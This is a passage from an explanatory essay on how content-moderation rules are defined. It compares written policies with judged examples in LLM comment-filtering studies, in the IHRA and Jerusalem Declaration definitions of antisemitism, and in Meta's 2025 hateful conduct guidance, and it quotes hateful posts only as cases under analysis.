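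Everyone then built three filters, in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- labeling: the person marked more comments, and a simple statistical program learned from the marks;
- keyword rules: the person listed words and combinations of words, and the filter removed comments that contained them;
- prompts: the person described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with a few examples if desired, and GPT-4 applied the description.

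The prompts did best on F1, averaging 0.11 above keyword rules and 0.14 above labeling, because they caught many more unwanted comments. Accuracy, the share of all comments that a filter sorted correctly, was the same for all three, so for each extra comment the prompts correctly removed, they must have removed about one more by mistake. Participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments on average, so the prompts caught about eight more of these than keyword rules did and wrongly removed about eight more of the others.

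The method people found easiest depended on what they knew about their own preferences. People who could not explain their reactions to comments preferred labeling, which they also rated as less demanding and less frustrating. Those who could describe a general kind of comment, such as calls for violence, found prompts easiest. Keyword rules suited people who wanted to avoid a particular subject, such as news of a bombing that had affected them. When asked which tool they would use in real life, participants showed no clear overall preference.

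People who wrote prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average, and then got stuck. One participant couldn't get the model to tell threats from harmless uses of "shoot" and "kill". Another wanted to remove "obvious disinformation" about Portland, Oregon, but the model's classifications didn't match their idea of what was obvious. Many then tried the other methods inside the prompt, listing insulting words or pasting in comments that the filter had got wrong. This sometimes failed too. One person complained that a comment stayed up after they had copied it into the prompt as an example of what to remove.

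The labeling filter was at a disadvantage because it used a much simpler program than GPT-4, which had already learned a great deal about insults and politics. Giving GPT-4 the same marked comments would have been a fairer test. The winners of the 2025 competition on annotators' disagreements did something similar when they showed a language model each annotator's past labels. Wang and colleagues' study supports the practical conclusion that people with fifteen minutes get further by describing what they dislike to a capable model than by training a simple program from scratch.

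Participants had also judged 100 comments before they described what they wanted to remove. Some probably worked that out while judging, so even the best written descriptions may partly reflect those examples.

### Examples in place of the policy

In the other half of *ModerationBench*, Majumdar and colleagues replaced the guidelines and detailed notes with 100 example posts: ten that Bluesky had put under each of the nine labels, and ten safe ones. They chose the labeled examples in three ways. Random examples came from all posts with a given label. Typical examples were the posts closest to that label's average, according to software that represents posts as points in a space. Similar examples were the ten posts under each label that most resembled the post in question.

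Most models did best with typical examples. On the random posts, Gemini's F1 was 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with the full policy, and GPT-5.6's was 0.42 with examples and 0.41 with the policy. The open-weight models all did worse with examples than with the policy, including Gemma, which fell from 0.52 to 0.47.

Across ten models, the share of harmless random posts wrongly flagged was 28.7% when the examples were similar to the post being judged, compared with 17.2% for random examples and 13.6% for typical ones. Many of the extra false alarms were for rudeness. This is probably because the safe examples all came from institutions such as universities and news organisations, which implied a definition of what was allowed. If a user swears about the weather, the most similar "rude" examples will be full of swearing and the safe ones will contain none, so a model that looks for the closest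 match will find no example of permitted swearing. Chen and Zhang's language models did better with similar cases, but their collections included comments that the same community's moderators had seen and kept.

The open-weight models also had more chances to raise a false alarm, as Shieldstral does with its ten questions. The examples did not fit into a single prompt, so the researchers asked these models about sexual, graphic and hostile content separately and counted a post as unsafe if any of the three answers was "unsafe".

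Mazzoni and Failla avoided some of these problems by giving models the full list of rules, first alone and then with past decisions. With five similar cases for each post, Jev generally got better at naming the rule a post had broken. Laya often just flagged more or fewer posts, without getting better at telling violations from harmless content. Examples can thus change how readily a model flags posts without improving its grasp of the concept, and counting only the violations it catches is not enough to distinguish the two effects.

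Examples also cost much more than the policy. Gemini cost $41 to check all 4,000 posts with the full policy, $113 with typical examples and $494 with similar ones. GPT-5.6 cost $63 with the policy and $2,001 with typical examples. At Gemini's rates, checking the 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected from Bluesky in ten months would cost about $12 million with the policy and $32 million with typical examples. Gemma ran about 6.5 times more slowly with examples. Google's safety filter also blocked Gemini from answering about 11.4% of the moderated posts in the tests with examples, compared with at most 0.7% with the policy, perhaps because the examples were explicit.

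### How equal the two methods are

Gemini's scores of 0.60 and 0.59 on random posts come from very few cases. The published figures fit a set with 24 unsafe posts, slightly fewer than the researchers' overall rate implies. Gemini found 16 of them with either method. It flagged 29 posts in all when it had the policy and 30 when it had examples:

F1 with the policy = 2 × 16 / (24 + 29) = 0.60

F1 with examples = 2 × 16 / (24 + 30) = 0.59

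The two methods differ by only one false alarm, but with 24 unsafe posts, even a gap of several posts could have been due to chance, so this comparison can't show that they are equally good. The near-moderated posts are better evidence because they include about 350 unsafe ones. On these, Gemini scored 0.83 with the policy and 0.84 with examples, Gemma 0.81 and 0.82, and GPT-5.6 0.79 and 0.76. For capable models, 100 examples can replace about 2,800 words of guidelines and notes.

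The prompts with examples also included definitions. To save space, the researchers removed the guidelines and notes from these prompts but kept the one-sentence description of every label. A model given ten posts marked "intolerance" was also told that the label means discrimination against protected groups. This supports using judged examples to supplement a short definition, but not the claim that examples alone convey a concept, because every model was given a definition.

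The reference labels also came from definitions. Majumdar and colleagues used Bluesky's descriptions of its labels as the "sole basis for annotation rather than annotator intuition". After a pilot, they added a codebook with explicit rules for cases such as artistic nudity, figurative threats and political criticism. A high score therefore means that a model matched labels produced by applying a written definition. Such a test can't detect anything that Bluesky's users consider intolerance but the definition omits, because the reference labels omit it too.

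This ought to favour the policy, so the result with examples is more impressive. The examples were labelled with Bluesky's verdicts, and the researchers disagreed with about one in six of those in the moderated set. Models still learned enough from them to match the decisions the researchers had made by applying the definitions. One explanation is that the models already had definitions and learned from the examples how strictly to apply them. They seem to have learned the same thing from the detailed notes, which listed what to leave up.

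Methods with similar F1 scores can also lead to different decisions. On the random posts, Gemma flagged about 70 when it had examples, including 22 of the 24 unsafe ones. With the policy it flagged 38, including 16 of the unsafe ones. On the moderated posts, Gemma gave the same label with both methods 82% of the time. In 27 cases, it called a moderated post safe with the policy and unsafe with examples, and the researchers' labels matched its policy-based label in 22 of them. Several of these posts contained mild insults such as "You're going to hell". The researchers had judged them safe under their codebook, but Bluesky's moderators had flagged them, and so did Gemma when it learned from the moderators' verdicts. Scored against those verdicts, the labels Gemma gave with examples would have been right in all 27 cases.

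## Two disputes in which the examples did the defining

When a written policy conflicts with past verdicts, someone has to decide which is the real rule. People have argued about this in public. Governments, a political party and universities have fought over the examples attached to a definition of antisemitism. In January 2025, reporters obtained the examples that Meta had written for its moderators, and readers could compare them with the published policy.

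### Two sentences and eleven examples

An agency of the European Union produced a working definition of antisemitism in 2005. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted its version in May 2016. IHRA's *Working definition of antisemitism* begins by calling antisemitism "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". Its second sentence lists Jews, non-Jews, their property and Jewish institutions as possible targets.

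These sentences settle very little on their own. They show that a non-Jew can be a victim, and the word "may" implies that antisemitism need not take the form of hatred, but they don't identify the perception. A police officer who hears someone claim that Jews own the newspapers must already know that the definition covers this kind of perception.

The eleven examples supply what is missing. One covers myths of a world Jewish conspiracy and Jewish control of the media, and another covers Holocaust denial. Seven concern Israel. They include claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour, holding Israel to standards that nobody applies to other democracies, and comparing its policy with that of the Nazis.

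Most of IHRA's examples describe kinds of statement rather than particular cases that someone has judged. "Holding Jews collectively responsible for actions of the state of Israel" is a short rule, and the whole list resembles a definition joined by "or". IHRA hedges the list by saying that the examples "could", depending on context, be antisemitic, and that criticism of Israel "similar to that leveled against any other country" is not. Someone who calls the founding of both Israel and Australia racist fits both one of the examples and the exception, and IHRA doesn't say which takes precedence.

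Supporters think the examples are the most useful part of the definition. American Jewish Committee (2020), from an organisation that helped draft the definition, explains that it was meant for monitors and police and that trainers of British police cadets soon used it. A briefing by the Antisemitism Policy Trust says the definition includes examples about Israel because people repeat old slanders with "Israel" or "Zionist" in place of "Jew". An officer who knew only the old forms would miss the new ones. IHRA lists 43 countries that have adopted or endorsed the definition, and credits it with helping monitors track antisemitism across borders.

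### With or without the list

It is unclear whether someone who adopts the definition also adopts the examples. IHRA's members voted for the two-sentence definition and added that the examples "may serve as illustrations". The European Commission presents them as examples "under the working definition", which ties them more closely to the definition.

The British Labour Party tried to separate the IHRA definition of antisemitism from its examples. In July 2018 its National Executive Committee approved a code of conduct that quoted the two-sentence definition but left out or reworded four examples: accusing Jews of being more loyal to Israel than to their own countries, calling Israel's existence a racist endeavour, holding Israel to a double standard, and comparing its policies to those of the Nazis. The code still condemned the charge of disloyalty, but it accepted comparisons between Israel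 and historical wrongs unless there was evidence of antisemitic intent.

Many Jewish organisations objected that a party with a record of complaints about antisemitism was rewriting the standard by which others would judge it. Many Palestinians and their supporters objected to the full list because they wanted to be free to describe Israel, whose creation had displaced Palestinians, as racist. In September the committee adopted all eleven examples, with a short statement that this would not undermine free expression about Israel or the rights of Palestinians. Jeremy Corbyn, the party's leader, had proposed a longer statement protecting members who called the circumstances of Israel's foundation racist, but the committee did not support it.

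Hardly anyone in this dispute objected to the two-sentence definition, because it ruled out nothing that either side wanted to say. The argument was entirely about four of the listed examples. Corbyn's proposal would in effect have added a twelfth, an example of speech that was not antisemitic.

### Counting incidents and punishing people

Kenneth Stern, an American lawyer, led the drafting of the definition while he worked for the American Jewish Committee. He told Congress in 2017 that he and his colleagues had written it so that people collecting data in different countries would count the same things, and that nobody should use it to police speech at universities.

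His distinction matters because the text says only that its examples "could" be antisemitic. A monitor who counts a doubtful statement as an incident adds a small error to a total, but a university that treats the same statement as proven antisemitism may discipline a student for a political opinion. Supporters can answer that the text tells users to consider context, and that a university which ignores antisemitism aimed at "Zionists" fails its Jewish students.

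IHRA calls the definition "non-legally binding", but officials can give it legal force. In 2019 Donald Trump ordered agencies that enforce civil rights law in federally funded programmes to consider the definition, along with its examples where they might help prove discriminatory intent. He reaffirmed the order in January 2025. That month Harvard settled lawsuits brought on behalf of Jewish students and agreed to use the definition, including its examples, when applying its anti-discrimination rules. In New York City, Mayor Eric Adams adopted the definition by executive order in June 2025. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, revoked that order on his first day in January 2026, along with every other order Adams had issued since his indictment in 2024.

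### An answer in examples

In March 2021 a group of scholars of Jewish history, the Holocaust and the Middle East published a rival text, *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021). It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". This is clearer than IHRA's "a certain perception", but it doesn't settle the dispute about Israel either, because people disagree about when hostility to a Jewish state is hostility to Jews "as Jews". The scholars therefore added 15 guidelines, ten of them about Israel and Palestine. They criticised IHRA for putting too much emphasis on Israel, but the share of their guidelines on the subject is slightly higher than the share of IHRA's examples (67% against 64%). They say they were responding to IHRA's emphasis and to a public need for guidance.

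| Statement or act | IHRA's examples | Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that Jews control the media | could be antisemitic | antisemitic |
| Blaming Jews everywhere for what Israel does | could be antisemitic | antisemitic on its face |
| Using blood libel imagery against Israel | could be antisemitic | antisemitic on its face |
| Calling the existence of a State of Israel a racist endeavour | could be antisemitic | not on its face, if the criticism rests on evidence |
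| Applying a double standard to Israel | could be antisemitic | not in itself |
| Comparing Israeli policy with that of the Nazis | could be antisemitic | no direct verdict; comparing Israel with apartheid is not in itself antisemitic |
| Boycotting Israel | not mentioned | not in itself |

The two lists agree on the old slanders about Jews but differ over criticism of Israel. The Jerusalem Declaration also has five guidelines on what is not antisemitic on its face, where IHRA has only one sentence, which exempts criticism similar to that made of other countries. Even so, the scholars had to explain their own examples. One guideline makes it antisemitic to deny Jews in Israel the right "to exist and flourish, collectively and individually, as Jews", while another permits support for a single state shared with Palestinians. They reconcile the two by saying that the right belongs to the Jewish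 inhabitants, whatever the state's constitution or name.

The Jerusalem Declaration concedes that no document can anticipate every future form of antisemitism, and it is not meant to be used as a hate speech code. It has not ended the argument. The pro-Israel group NGO Monitor, in *The Jerusalem Declaration's Bogus Definition of Anti-Semitism*, defends the IHRA definition as filling a vacuum that had fostered "willful blindness" towards the sources of hate crimes. An article in New Politics that prefers the declaration complains that both pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian critics want to define antisemitism by choosing a side in the conflict.

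A writer in the Jewish Journal observed that in both the Jerusalem Declaration and its rival, the definition was the easy part and the guidelines contain the important distinctions. That supports the critics who hold that a set of examples carries a definition of its own. The two documents differ most visibly in their choice of cases, the first of the five points where a definition can enter. But anyone can read both lists and see which item is in dispute, and defenders of written definitions can claim that as a success. The dispute gives less support to advocates of judged examples, because both lists consist mainly of general statements. It also doesn't show whether two officials with the same list would reach the same verdict on a real speech. Testing that would require giving each list to a separate group and comparing how often members of each group agree.

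### Allow and remove

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and loosened it. It kept the core ban on direct attacks against people because of a protected characteristic. Its marked-up comparison with the earlier version shows that it deleted the bans on comparing people to filth, denying that a group exists and declaring hatred for a group. It added permission to allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress.

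The same week, two news outlets published parts of the guidance Meta gives its moderators. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) described training materials containing hypothetical posts marked "Allow" or "Remove". Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* reproduced further examples. These are judged examples in the strict sense, except that the posts are hypothetical. The table compares some of them with the published policy.

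| Post | Verdict | What a reader of the published policy would expect |
|---|---|---|
| "Trans people are mentally ill" | allow | allow, since the policy permits it expressly |
| An obscene curse aimed at Jews | remove | remove, since the policy names the word |
| "Immigrants are all thieves" | allow | allow, after working out that only the first tier protects immigrants and theft is no longer in it |
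| "Mexican immigrants are trash!" | allow | probably remove, as an insult about worthlessness aimed at a nationality |
| "Japanese are all Yakuza" | allow | probably remove, as an allegation of "basic criminality" against a nationality |
| "Black people are all drug dealers" | remove | remove, for the same reason |
| A trans person is "an it" | allow | unclear, since the policy bans "dehumanizing speech" |

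For the first three posts, the examples only spelled out what a careful reader could have inferred. The verdict on the post about Mexican immigrants implies a rule that the published policy doesn't mention. Mexicans are a protected nationality, while immigrants have only partial protection, and the verdict implies that adding the weaker characteristic removes the protection of the stronger one, as it did under Facebook's 2017 rule on subsets. The published rule on occupation has the opposite effect, because pairing an occupation with a protected characteristic adds protection.

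The last example settled what "dehumanizing" means in Meta's policy. The earlier policy had specifically banned calling transgender people "it", and Meta deleted that line. Platformer found it hard to imagine speech more dehumanizing. Meta now applies the word mainly to comparisons with animals, germs and subhuman beings, so readers who took it in its ordinary sense would have expected more protection than they had.

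### Where the examples gave out

The published excerpts give no reason for the verdicts on Japanese and Black people. Both posts accuse a whole group of crime. A moderator might infer that Meta protects Black people more, that drug dealing is more serious than belonging to a gang, or that Meta is treating the Yakuza remark as a joke. Each guess leads to a different verdict on the next post.

The reason given for another pair of examples could mislead moderators. The materials tell them to allow "Migrants are no better than vomit" but remove "Muslims make me want to throw up", because the second claims that a group "causes sickness". A moderator who applied that reason would also remove "Migrants make me want to throw up". But Meta's policy puts such statements in its second tier, which doesn't protect migrants, so this post should stay up. Here moderators need the written rule to correct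 what the examples would probably teach them.

After publication, a Meta spokesman told The Intercept that the company had mislabelled one example, a post that placed a slur for transgender people beneath a photo of a 17-year-old girl. Meta had meant to label it for removal. Moderators would have struggled to notice the error, because the materials no longer treated the word as a slur and allowed a similar post beneath a photo of high school students. If Meta had written "remove, because the target is a child" beside the example, the mistake would have been obvious.

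Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had also deleted a sentence explaining that it bans such speech because the speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote offline violence. Moderators now have less guidance about the rule's purpose when a post is unlike any of the examples.

### Who objected, and what became public

The legal scholar Kate Klonick told The Intercept that content rules had always been political, and that calling the new ones more neutral was "a farce and a lie". Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had often criticised Meta for removing too much, but thought these examples showed a political change, not just more freedom of expression. Meta argues that the old rules suppressed ordinary debate and caught innocent people. Benjamin Good, its director of content policy, told an Australian royal commission on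 antisemitism in July 2026 that Jewish users had lost posts speaking out against antisemitism, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

Some of Meta's changes made its policy more transparent. The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) concerned two posts, one objecting to a transgender woman in a women's bathroom and the other to a transgender girl in a race. Before January 2025, moderators had unpublished instructions to allow calls for excluding people from sports on the basis of gender, and only specialist teams could allow such calls about bathrooms. The new policy states both exceptions publicly. The Board split over whether the posts broke the old rules but unanimously found that they did not break the new ones. This agreement is evidence for written definitions, although a minority thought human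 rights law required Meta to remove both posts.

The Board also asked Meta to drop the word "transgenderism" from the policy, because critics see it as presenting trans identity as an ideology. The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board's warning* reported in 2026 that Meta was still "assessing feasibility". The word matters to the people it describes, but replacing it with "gender identity" would probably change no verdicts, whereas changing the verdict on one example about immigrants could affect many others.

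### What changed afterwards

Meta continues to explain its rules through examples. The royal commission examined company talking points that, according to GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes*, still allowed the statements "gay people are sinners" and "immigrants are criminals".

Facebook removed 5.8 million items as hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission* reported that Instagram's removals fell from 7.4 million to 2 million. We can't tell from these figures how much the new examples mattered, because Meta also stopped searching for most hateful posts and began to rely on users' reports. Good said he didn't know why removals fell.

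In a statement quoted in The Christian Century's *Instagram is rife with antisemitic content, report says*, Meta says that violations have not become more common and that it has kept every protection specific to antisemitism, including the ban on using "Zionist" as a stand-in for "Jew". Both claims depend on how hate speech is defined. Posts that Meta now allows no longer count as violations, so the violation rate could hold steady under the narrower policy even if posts the old policy banned became more common. The general rules had also protected Jews. The 2025 training materials allowed "Jews are flat out greedier than Christians", while the Jerusalem Declaration gives the claim that Jews are inherently stingy as an example of antisemitism.

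The Meta case is the clearest support for the view that examples carry hidden definitions, because users could read the policy but not the verdicts that interpreted it. It also partly supports advocates of judged examples, since readers learned more about the new boundary from a few posts than from Meta's announcement. The case does not show what moderators did when the policy and the verdicts conflicted, or whether publishing a verdict would bring Meta and its critics closer to agreement.

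A later ruling suggests that one verdict may not be enough. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, from September 2026, concerned a fabricated video of a Scottish councillor welcoming refugees "even if they rape our women". Meta thought the video accused only some refugees. As in the German case the year before, a majority of the Board overruled the company and read the accusation as covering the whole group. A minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, not refugees, so they saw the German verdict as a precedent for a different kind of post.
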